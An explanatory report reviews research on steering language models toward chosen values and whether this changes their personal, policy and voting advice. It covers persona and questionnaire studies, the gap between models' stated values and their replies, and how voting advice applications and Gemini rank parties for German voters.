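# Do language models steered toward particular values give different voting, policy and personal advice?

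## What does it mean to steer a model's values, and what would count as different advice?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further on judgements about which answers are better, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. By default, every user gets the same assistant. This works well for questions about arithmetic or the capital of Peru, but less well for questions such as which party to vote for or whether to leave a job, where a good answer depends partly on what the person asking cares about. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, give this as their reason for wanting models that adapt to each user's values.

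Value steering means any method of making a model's output reflect chosen values. A user can do it by typing a sentence, a company can offer it as a setting, and a developer can alter the model itself. A common way to check whether it worked is an opinion questionnaire, which records the model's stated opinions, meaning what it says it thinks when asked directly. A recommendation, by contrast, is the option that the model's advice tells the user to take or clearly encourages. A model could move from "disagree" to "strongly agree" on a statement about taxes and still recommend the same party to the user.

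### How many people ask

So far, few people ask chatbots for voting advice, though young people are more willing to. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, researchers asked 1,220 members of the LISS panel, a standing Dutch survey panel, how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. De León, Votta and colleagues reported on polling day that about one in ten said they were likely to, and 13% said they might.

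| Age | Likely to ask | Might ask | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

They scaled the one in ten up to 1.8 million people, which is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be nearer 1.3 million. The figures also measure intentions. Some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit they were considering it, as de León and colleagues suspect, and others who said "likely" may not have followed through.

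American surveys from the 2026 midterm campaign come closer to measuring actual use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. An article on the survey by the news site FingerLakes1.com (2026) gives the share as 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Most of these users wanted candidates' positions or a fact check. Forty percent, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The 40% figure is based on 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points either way, and asking how to choose is a looser request than asking whom to choose. Many more adults are comfortable with using AI for this purpose than report doing so. In Verasight's *Views on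 AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, about 37% were very or somewhat comfortable with using AI to help choose a candidate.

Personal advice is harder to count. Pew Research Center (2026) found that at most a quarter of American adults used chatbots for medical advice, and at most a quarter used them for diet and fitness information, but these topics are only part of personal advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that 25% of the requests for personal advice contained a conflict between values. In the other 75%, a user's values may have made little difference to which advice was suitable.

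### An invented case

A hypothetical user faces such a conflict. She is 46, and her employer has offered her a promotion that would move her to Singapore for three years. Her father is 81, lives alone twenty minutes away, and has begun to need help with meals and medication. She describes this to a chatbot and asks what she should do.

Suppose she sends the message twice, in separate conversations. In one, the chatbot is told that she ranks achievement first among her values and care for family much lower. In the other, the ranking is reversed. The job, the father and the wording of the question stay the same, so any systematic difference between the replies comes from the values.

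### Whose values: the model's or the user's

Researchers can bring a ranking like this into the conversation in two ways, and studies often mix them. A role persona assigns an identity or set of values to the model, as in "You are someone who puts achievement first." A user profile describes the person the model advises, as in "I am someone who puts achievement first." *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to sort a large literature, calling the first approach role-playing and the second personalization.

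The two prompts differ by a couple of words, but they set different tasks. A model with a role persona does its task well if it sounds like an achievement-first person, no matter who is asking. A model with a user profile is meant to serve that user's priorities. Suppose the chatbot has the achievement-first persona and the family-first version of the woman asks the question. Playing the role faithfully means telling her to go to Singapore, though serving her own priorities probably means telling her to stay. So an experiment in which a persona changes the replies doesn't show whether a user's own values would have changed them. Tseng and colleagues note that playing a role and serving the user can both be goals in the same scenario, and a product with a "personality" setting and a memory of its user would combine them.

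Much of the work on role personas uses them to make a model stand in for survey respondents, not to study advice. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common formats: direct assignment ("You are a..."), the third person ("Think of a..."), and a short interview in which the persona has already answered a question about itself. The papers also conveyed the persona's identity in three ways, with a plain description, a category label such as "gender: female", or only a name like "Ms. Garcia". Lutz and colleagues then tested all nine combinations on five openly available models. The interview format and the names produced less stereotyped self-descriptions, and survey answers closer to those of the real groups. Two studies that both "gave the model a persona" may therefore have steered it in rather different ways. The tasks were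 self-descriptions, social media bios and survey questions, so the results concern the opinions a model states and are only indirect evidence of the advice it would give.

Most studies of voting advice use user profiles. The researcher gives a chatbot a voter's positions, asks which party fits, and often compares the reply with the result from a voting advice application. These applications are websites that use a published formula to match a voter's answers on policy statements to parties' positions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ran a test of this kind in 2025, in which the chatbot was meant to match the voters' values.

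User profiles also differ in how much they contain. The label "I am a conservative" leaves the model to infer the user's values, which makes stereotyping more likely. A list of positions on thirty policies leaves less to infer, but it covers only politics and would hardly help with the father and the job. For personal advice, researchers want a more general profile.

### Schwartz values

Researchers often use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed that people everywhere recognize the same basic values but rank them differently. The original version has 10 values and the refined one has 19, including achievement, stimulation, tradition, personal security, and caring for the people one is close to. None of them counts as good or bad in itself.

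Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a person who ranks achievement high will tend to rank power fairly high as well. Values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has four broad regions. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement, is opposite self-transcendence, which includes caring, and openness to change is opposite conservation. The invented user's dilemma is therefore between values on opposite sides of the circle. It also involves values she did not mention, such as the stimulation of a new country or a traditional sense of what children owe their parents. Because opposite values conflict, no piece of advice can serve all 19 at once, and fitting advice to a person means deciding which values to sacrifice.

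The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures how a person ranks values. In its 57-item form, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who finds success important, and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. Researchers average the ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's overall average. If the invented user averages 4.0 across the questionnaire and 5.5 on the achievement items, her achievement score is +1.5. The subtraction corrects for some people's habit of agreeing with everything. A negative score therefore means only that a person rates a value below their own average. A woman can love her father a good deal and still score −0.2 on caring if she averages 3.8 on the caring items and 4.0 overall.

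### How steering works

The simplest method is to place a persona prompt, a line of text describing who the model is, before the conversation. This doesn't change the model itself, so deleting the line undoes the steering.

A value description, also placed in the prompt, spells out priorities instead of an identity. It can describe the model or the user. One version lists everything: Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote out all 19 values with definitions and a label for each, from "Strongly prioritizes" down to "Much lower priority". Another version supplies only the values that matter for the question at hand. To pick them, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model give each value *v* a relevance score *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the user's question, and multiplied it by the user's own score *u* from the questionnaire:

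*s*(*v*) = *u*(*v*) × *r*(*v*)

The prompt targets the two values with the highest products of relevance and user score, and plays down relevant values that the user scores negatively. For the achievement-first user, suppose that achievement and caring both have relevance 1 and stimulation has 0.5, and that her own scores are +1.5, −0.2 and +0.6. The products are 1.5, −0.2 and 0.3, so the prompt tells the model to favour achievement and stimulation and give caring less weight, which points fairly clearly to Singapore. If her caring score were +0.9 instead, ranking family second, the targets would be achievement and caring. The prompt would then favour both sides of her dilemma, leaving the model with little more guidance than it had without her values. The method gives its clearest instructions for people with lopsided priorities, who may not be the people who most need advice.

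Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it writes. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one that strongly expresses a value and one that does not, and use the differences in activations to compute a direction for that value. They then add this direction to the activations while the model writes a new reply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh computed one direction per value and added at most two at a time, because three or more tended to weaken each other and risked making the text less coherent.

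Fine-tuning changes what the model has learned. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a form of it called direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For an achievement-tuned model, the preferred answer is the one that expresses achievement. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small add-on for each value, called a LoRA adapter, which a developer can attach or remove.

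Activation steering and fine-tuning require access to the model's internals or its training, so someone using a commercial chatbot can steer it only through the prompt. Both methods also depend on the example texts. If the achievement examples differ from the others mainly in vocabulary, with more talk of goals and success, the model may learn to talk that way about any option.

### What can change in the advice

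The model's replies to the invented user can differ between her two profiles in which option they recommend, which reasons they stress, or whether they recommend anything. The table shows an invented pair of replies for each kind of difference.

| What changes | Reply when achievement ranks first | Reply when care for family ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| The option | Take the post and pay for daily help for your father. | Turn the post down and ask for a senior role at home. |
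| The reasons only | Ask to start six months later: you keep the promotion and arrive better prepared. | Ask to start six months later: you have time to settle your father's care yourself. |
| The willingness only | Take the post. | There are good arguments on both sides, and only you can weigh them. |

A model abstains when it gives no recommendation, either by refusing or by setting out both sides without a verdict. Its advice is generic when it stays much the same across different user profiles. A reply that opens with "since family means so much to you" but otherwise matches the reply for a different profile word for word is still generic, because the model has repeated the profile without using it.

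A study can find one of these changes and miss the others, often because of how it measures them. If researchers make the model name exactly one party, they can learn which option it picks but not whether it would abstain. If they score the text for the values it expresses, they learn about the model's reasons. Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored values, and they say they were not trying to predict users' choices or agree with them. A model could score high on their measure and still fit the middle row of the table, where both women hear the same thing.

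Abstentions can also hide a difference or create one. Suppose researchers collect 100 replies for each of her profiles. With achievement first, the model says "go" 60 times, says "stay" 20 times and abstains 20 times. With family first, it says "go" 15 times, says "stay" 5 times and abstains 80 times, so she mostly gets no advice. The researchers can correctly calculate the share of "go" replies with or without the abstentions. If they drop them, "go" makes up 75% of the recommendations under both profiles, and they will report generic advice. If they keep them, they will report that "go" falls from 60% to 15% of replies.

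Sometimes the same advice suits different values. If her father were moving in with her sister next month, "take the post" might be sound advice under either ranking. For this reason, Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept only scenarios in which people with different priorities could reasonably defend either side. A chatbot can also answer the same message differently on two occasions, so differing replies are evidence of steering only if replies under different profiles disagree more often than repeated replies under the same profile.

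## When a persona changes a model's questionnaire answers, do its replies to users change in the same way?

A role persona can greatly change a model's stated opinions, especially if the model is large. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and scores answers from −10 to +10 on two scales, one from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model took the test as 200,000 invented people, with descriptions as short as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and ran the test again.

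The table gives the average shift each label caused. Positive numbers are shifts toward the economic right or toward authority. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
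| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and it moved the three large ones by about a third of the width of the social scale. The left-libertarian label had much less effect. Under most personas the models were already in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, so they had less room to move that way. But this doesn't explain why three of the four small models moved right on economics under a left-libertarian label. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under that label than under the right-authoritarian one. A small exploratory comparison with GPT-5.1, a commercial model,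 gave a broadly similar pattern. Personas without a label also affected the answers. Models answered further to the right than average when given the persona of a business person, and further to the left when given the persona of someone interested in history.

Some of these shifts are no bigger than the effect of rewording the prompt. When Bernardelle and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, Mistral's average position moved by 1.57 points, compared with about 1.42 under the left-libertarian label. For Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrasing moved the average by 0.73 points, compared with roughly 8.6 under the right-authoritarian label. The small shifts may therefore be mostly noise, though the large ones are hard to explain that way.

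All of these answers came from a forced choice among four options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had already given the same test to ten models of the time without forcing them to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked a valid option, and even the model that picked one most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the invalid replies, 63% gave arguments for both sides. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements when only the opening question changed, for instance from asking for its "thoughts" to asking for its "view". Models' answers also changed when they replied in free text. Newer models may be more consistent, but a persona can still change an answer that the model would never have given a user unless forced to choose.

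In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity in 13 small open-weight models that took personality questionnaires. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answer options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, changes that should not matter explained more of the variation than the choice of persona.

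### Scoring replies instead of questionnaires

A questionnaire shift matters to users only if the model's replies shift with it. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the replies do shift. They measured the ten original Schwartz values in eight open-weight models, first with the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then through replies to everyday requests.

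The replies came from Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real queries with five prewritten replies each. Some queries are from conversations with chatbots, others from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. To tag the replies with values, 681 people filled in the 21-item questionnaire and rated how similar replies were to their own thinking. Each reply got about 46 ratings. A reply was tagged with tradition, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' tradition scores. A reply could have several tags or none.

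Song and colleagues did not score text that the models wrote. They computed how probable each ready-made reply was as the model's response to the query. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a log-probability for the whole reply. This is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the reply. The score for a value *v* is

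score(*v*) = (1 / |*S*(*v*)|) × Σ over *s* [ (1 / |*R*(*v*, *s*)|) × Σ over *r* log *P*(*r* | *s*) ]

Here *S*(*v*) is the set of queries with at least one reply tagged *v*, *R*(*v*, *s*) is the set of such replies to query *s*, and *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of reply *r* given query *s*. Averaging the log-probabilities of the tagged replies to each query, then averaging over the queries, gives the model's score for *v*. Suppose one query has two replies tagged "tradition", with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one, at −200. The query averages are −160 and −200, so the model's tradition score is −180. Averaging within each query first keeps a query with many tagged replies from dominating the score.

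Even without personas, the questionnaires and the replies ranked a model's values differently. The two questionnaires had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but the replies' correlations with them were only 0.31 and 0.28. Longer replies have lower log-probabilities because they contain more text, so Song and colleagues repeated the comparison using the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). The correlations fell to −0.04 and −0.16.

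Questionnaire scores were more informative for people than for models. Song and colleagues derived the tags using four fifths of the human raters and tested them on the remaining fifth, who also identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire scores. It is therefore reasonable to expect a link between questionnaire answers and replies, but the models mostly lacked one.

### What the personas changed

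Song and colleagues then gave seven of the models eight role personas in four opposing pairs: male and female, aged 20 to 39 and over 80, right-wing and left-wing, below university education and university or above. Each prompt stated the persona, such as "You are a female", and asked the model to think, behave and talk accordingly. For each persona, they measured how far the model's score on each of the ten values moved from its score without a persona. They compared these shifts with differences among 37,398 European Social Survey respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. For example, they compared the right-wing persona's shifts with how right-wing respondents differed from the whole sample.

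Their measure was cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two sets of shifts and ignores their size. For an example using only two values, if people over 80 score 0.3 lower than average on stimulation and 0.4 higher on tradition, their shift is (−0.3, +0.4). If the persona moves the model by (−0.6, +0.8), multiplying the shifts value by value and adding the products gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The length of a shift is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 0.5 for the people and 1 for the model. Dividing 0.5 by the product of the lengths gives a cosine of 1, because the model's shift is in exactly the same direction as the people's, although it is twice as large. A model shift of (+0.8, +0.6) would give 0, and (+0.6, −0.8) would give −1.

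| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +0.68 | +0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | +0.95 | +0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | +0.89 | +0.82 | +0.05 |
| Right-wing | +0.70 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | +0.86 | +0.78 | +0.65 |
| Below university | +0.53 | +0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | +0.10 | −0.42 | +0.35 |
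| Mean | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.03 |

With a persona, the models' questionnaire answers shifted roughly in line with how the real groups differ, though the match was poor for women and graduates. Their replies to users did not match those differences on average. The 40-item questionnaire agreed with the survey on whether a value rose or fell in 62 of 80 cases. The replies agreed in 40, the number expected by chance.

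The replies did shift. To compare them roughly with the questionnaires, Song and colleagues divided the average shift by the spread among the ten values in the model's starting profile. This gave 0.37 for the replies and 0.67 and 0.71 for the two questionnaires. The figure for real people was 0.20, so the questionnaire answers moved in the right direction but too far. A right-wing persona lowered universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, by 2.47 points on the 40-item questionnaire, while actual right-wing respondents were 0.12 below the average. Models without a persona tend to rate universalism high, which leaves more room for a drop, but a twentyfold difference still looks exaggerated.

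The mean of −0.03 also obscures a difference within every pair, where one persona matches its real group much better than the other does. Song and colleagues call this directional incoherence, but the shifts they publish for each value suggest, more specifically, that opposite personas pushed the replies in almost the same direction. The cosine between the right-wing and left-wing shifts was about 0.93 in the replies, compared with −0.84 on the 40-item questionnaire. For the pairs that differ in gender, age and education, it was between 0.86 and 0.92 in the replies. Real men and women differ from the average in opposite ways, so if both personas push the replies the same way, one will match its group, the other will not, and the two will roughly cancel in the mean.

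Adding a persona changed the replies, but the choice of persona made little difference. Reply length may be one reason. If any persona makes each word of polished, assistant-like text slightly less probable, long replies would lose the most probability, and so would any value whose tagged replies happen to be long. A few models with large shifts could also dominate the average, since at least six of the seven models agreed on the direction of a shift in only 14 of the 80 combinations of persona and value. A researcher who checked only whether a persona changed the replies would have counted this as successful steering.

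The test still differs from asking a model steered toward particular values for advice. The personas were demographic, so the model had to guess what a graduate or an 80-year-old values. A persona that named its values would leave less to guess. All eight personas gave the model a role to play, and none described the user. For the queries from Reddit and Dear Abby, the prompt asked the model to respond as if it were in the situation itself, which is a different task from advising the person who is.

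The ready-made replies may also be unlike anything the model would write. To check this, Song and colleagues sampled ten new replies to each query and ranked them with the five ready-made ones by probability. Across all models, the most probable ready-made reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For Gemma3-27B the median was 11, so for at least half the queries, all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the five. A persona could change what such a model writes but barely change how it ranks five replies it would hardly ever produce.

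The tags are noisy as well. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value will still reach a correlation of 0.30 about one time in fifty. There are 5,200 combinations of reply and value, so chance alone could have produced around 100 of the 286 value tags. The check on the remaining fifth of the raters is good evidence that the tags carry some real information. But this much noise would make a persona's effect on the replies harder to detect, a problem the questionnaires don't have.

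### Do models recognize what an item measures?

Song and colleagues argue that the gap arises because questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. An item about someone who wants to be rich is plainly about power. A model with a right-wing persona could recognize the value, draw on what it has learned about right-wing people and power, and answer to match. A user's question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend contains no such clue about which value is being measured.

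They first asked the models directly whether a given item measured a given value or personality trait. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the true matches and adds few false ones. F1 averaged 0.69 and 0.72 for the two value questionnaires, 0.83 and 0.80 for two personality questionnaires, and 0.09 for the ready-made replies. Noise in the tags probably explains part of that low score, since no model could recognize a value that a reply was tagged with only by chance.

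Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make it less obvious which value or trait each one measures. "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If models answer consistently because they recognize what an item measures, they should answer the rewritten items less consistently. The researchers measured consistency as the share of the variation in a model's answers that depends on which value or trait the item is about.

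| | Personality items | Value items |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition score, original → rewritten | 0.85 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| Consistency, original → rewritten | 49% → 24% | 53% → 43% |
| Models in which consistency fell | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Probability of so large a fall by chance | 0.004 | 0.078 |

The result supports the explanation well for personality but is only suggestive for values. However, the rewriting hid the values poorly. Models recognized them nearly as often as before, so a large fall in consistency was unlikely. Answers to the rewritten questionnaires also matched the replies better, with the rank correlation rising from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for personality.

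The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. Consistency rose from 42% to 61% on the original value items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten ones. Four pairs of models are thin evidence, and Song and colleagues found no such pattern for personality. The training did change the scores for the replies, but the values that rose or fell were different from those that did on the questionnaire.

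Song and colleagues gave the rewritten items only to models without personas. Their results give decent support to the recognition account as an explanation of why a model's questionnaire answers are consistent with each other, but they don't show that recognition is also why personas shift questionnaire answers in the expected direction and not replies to users. Giving the rewritten items to models with personas would test this. If the account is right, the shifts in questionnaire answers should shrink or stop going in the expected direction.

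### Stated values and actions in other studies

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models, including the commercial GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used personas that named a trait outright. A prompt to be agreeable strongly raised the models' agreeableness scores on a questionnaire (a regression coefficient of 3.95). To test behaviour, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether it switched its answer. Studies of people suggest that an agreeable person should switch more often, but the agreeable persona made almost no difference to how often the models switched (a coefficient of 0.03, p = 0.67).

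This makes it less likely that Song and colleagues' result is specific to demographic personas or open-weight models. It isn't conclusive, though, because the persona may have changed behaviour that this task did not measure. An agreeable adviser, for example, can be warm and patient without giving up its view of a moral dilemma.

Han and colleagues also tested models without an assigned trait, to see whether their questionnaire scores predicted their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the exception, with 82% of its links running in the human direction. But when Song and colleagues gave personas to a version of the same model, its replies showed no match with the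 real groups (a cosine of −0.05). A model's questionnaire scores may therefore predict its behaviour in some tasks even if its replies don't reflect an assigned persona.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a milder gap in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. The models then chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The stated view and the chosen action conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases. Matches were likely, though, because the models agreed with most values and mostly chose the actions that expressed them. The researchers therefore relied on an F1 score for the disagreements, where guessing would give about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo only 0.18.

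If the recognition account is right, the match should be closer in this study than in Song and colleagues' replies, because a language model wrote the actions specifically to express or reject a value, often bluntly. In one action meant to show social power, the speaker makes a team's decisions and enforces its deadlines. Even so, there were mismatches, and their direction varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's were mostly cases where it endorsed a value and then chose the action against it, while GPT-3.5-turbo's were nearly always the reverse. A developer therefore could not correct for the gap by adjusting every model's questionnaire scores the same way.

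Shen and colleagues name the forced choice between two actions as a limit of their design. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this limit by comparing models' stated values with dialogue the models write themselves, in 4,941 scenarios. Stated values and dialogue still diverged in both commercial and open-weight models, and reasoning explicitly about the values beforehand did not close the gap. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

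## How closely does a model's party recommendation match a voting advice application?

Voting advice is easier to check than advice about a job or a father, because voting advice applications already turn a voter's opinions into a ranked list of parties. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) trace these websites to the 1980s in *Voting Advice Applications* and report that more than 80 countries have had at least one. Voters used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat around 26 million times before the 2025 federal election.

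### From answers to a ranking

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes a new version of the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, for every major election. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters puts together a list of political statements. In 2025 there were 38, including one about raising the minimum wage to 15 euros. The parties respond to each statement in advance with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". Voters then respond to the same statements, mark any they find especially important, choose which parties to compare, and get a ranking of those parties.

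The ranking comes from a points system described in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). A party gets 2 points if its answer matches the voter's, 1 point if the two answers are one step apart (such as "agree" and "neutral"), and 0 if they are opposites. Marking a statement as important doubles its points, and skipping it removes it from the calculation. The party's percentage is its points divided by the most it could have scored. In bpb's example, the voter skips two statements, marks seven as important and gives 29 normal weight, so the maximum is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. The four parties score 54, 49, 34 and 29 points, or 62.8%, 57.0%, 39.5% and 33.7%.

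The Swiss application smartvote ranks individual candidates and lets voters give more finely graded answers. According to its *Methodenbeschreibung* (method description, 2026), "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. If a voter says "yes" to four questions and a candidate answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes", the differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0. These add up to 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%. Voters can also give a question double or half weight.

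The sum of these differences is called the city-block distance, after the distance a person walks along a grid of streets. The Wahl-O-Mat's scoring is equivalent, since a party loses one point for each step between its answer and the voter's. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), the Dutch StemWijzer simply counts the statements on which voter and party agree, so a party gets no points for a close but different answer.

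For the Swiss elections of 2019 and 2023, smartvote used the Euclidean distance, which squares each difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Squaring gives large disagreements more weight. One complete disagreement counts as much as four half-way ones under the Euclidean rule, but only as much as two under the city-block rule.

These differences can change which party comes first. In the invented example below, a voter agrees with all eight statements and gives them equal weight.

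| Party's answers | Same answers (StemWijzer) | City-block (Wahl-O-Mat, smartvote since 2026) | Euclidean (smartvote in 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A: 5 agree, 3 disagree | 62.5% | 62.5% | 38.8% |
| Party B: 4 agree, 3 neutral, 1 disagree | 50.0% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Party C: 2 agree, 6 neutral | 25.0% | 62.5% | 56.7% |

Counting identical answers ranks Party A first, and city-block distance ranks Party B first. Euclidean distance ranks Party C first because its answers are never far from the voter's, even though it shares only two of the voter's eight opinions.

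Berdoz and colleagues found the same advantage for moderate answers in smartvote's 2023 data. If all of a party's candidates had softened their answers, for instance from "yes" to "rather yes", the party would have appeared about three times as often among the top recommendations under the Euclidean rule (an average gain of 207%). It would have appeared 46% more often under the city-block rule and 36% less often under a rule that counts identical answers. They estimate that changing the matching rule can shift how often voters see a party by up to 105%, and that choosing questions to suit a party can raise it by up to 261%. They suggested the city-block distance as a more robust replacement for the Euclidean one, and smartvote now uses it.

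### What a match can tell us

A voting advice application is still a good benchmark for a chatbot, because anyone can read its rule and the same answers always produce the same ranking. If a chatbot receives the same opinions and names a different party, it has placed the parties differently, combined the issues differently, been influenced by something else, or varied by chance.

A voting advice application compares voters and parties only on the issues on its list, so it can't establish whom someone should vote for. A voter may also care whether a candidate is honest, how a party behaved in government, or whether it has any chance of entering parliament. In the 2023 smartvote data, the top-ranked list of candidates belonged to the voter's preferred party in about 41% of cases under the Euclidean rule and 42% under the city-block rule. Where the two differed, some voters may have misjudged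 which party was closest to them, and others will have had good reasons for preferring another one. A chatbot that always agreed with an application would show that it can apply a voter's opinions consistently, which value steering requires, but the voter could still reasonably ignore its recommendation.

### The distance formula with importance weights

For the largest test of this kind, Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a city-block distance weighted by how much the voter cares about each issue. They call the result congruence:

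congruence(*j*) = −Σ over *i* [ *w*(*i*) × |*x*(*i*) − *z*(*i*, *j*)| ]

Here *x*(*i*) is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*(*i*, *j*) is party *j*'s position on it, and *w*(*i*) is how important the issue is to the voter. Congruence is 0 when the voter and party agree perfectly, and becomes more negative as they disagree more. The recommended party is the one with the highest congruence, or closest to 0.

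The next table applies it to an invented voter and two invented parties. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5, as in the study.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | North Party | South Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (1 = more services, 11 = lower taxes) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Immigration (1 = make it easier, 11 = restrict it) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Climate (1 = climate first, 11 = growth first) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

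The North Party is 1 point away from the voter on taxes, 5 on immigration and 0 on climate, so its congruence is −(5 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 0) = −20. The South Party's is −(5 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 3) = −26. The North Party's congruence is higher, so the formula recommends it, although the voter agrees completely with the South Party on immigration.

Now suppose immigration matters most to her, and she rates its importance 5 and that of taxes 3. The North Party falls to −28 and the South Party rises to −18, so the recommendation switches even though her opinions haven't changed. By this formula, a chatbot that considered her opinions but ignored her priorities would recommend the wrong party in one of the two cases.

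### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used data from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a survey conducted after the 2025 federal election. Respondents gave their positions on taxes, immigration and climate and rated the importance of each issue. For each of the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted, the researchers gave these positions and ratings to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and told it to name the party that person should vote for. This report calls each person's positions and ratings a user profile and the named party a recommendation.

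The prompt contained no party positions, so Gemini had to supply them itself. The formula used positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on numbered scales. The comparison covered seven German parties.

Gemini named the same party as the formula for 68% of the voters. This is good evidence that the profiles shaped the advice, because a model that recommended the same party to everyone would have matched the formula only as often as the formula chose that party. For the far-right AfD, that was about a fifth of the time.

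When the researchers repeated the whole test, Gemini gave 85% of the voters the same party as before and matched the formula for 67%. So about one voter in seven got a different party from the same answers, which could not happen with a voting advice application. Chance may account for a good part of the mismatch with the formula, but each party's share of the recommendations was almost identical in both runs, so chance can't explain why Gemini recommended some parties more than others.

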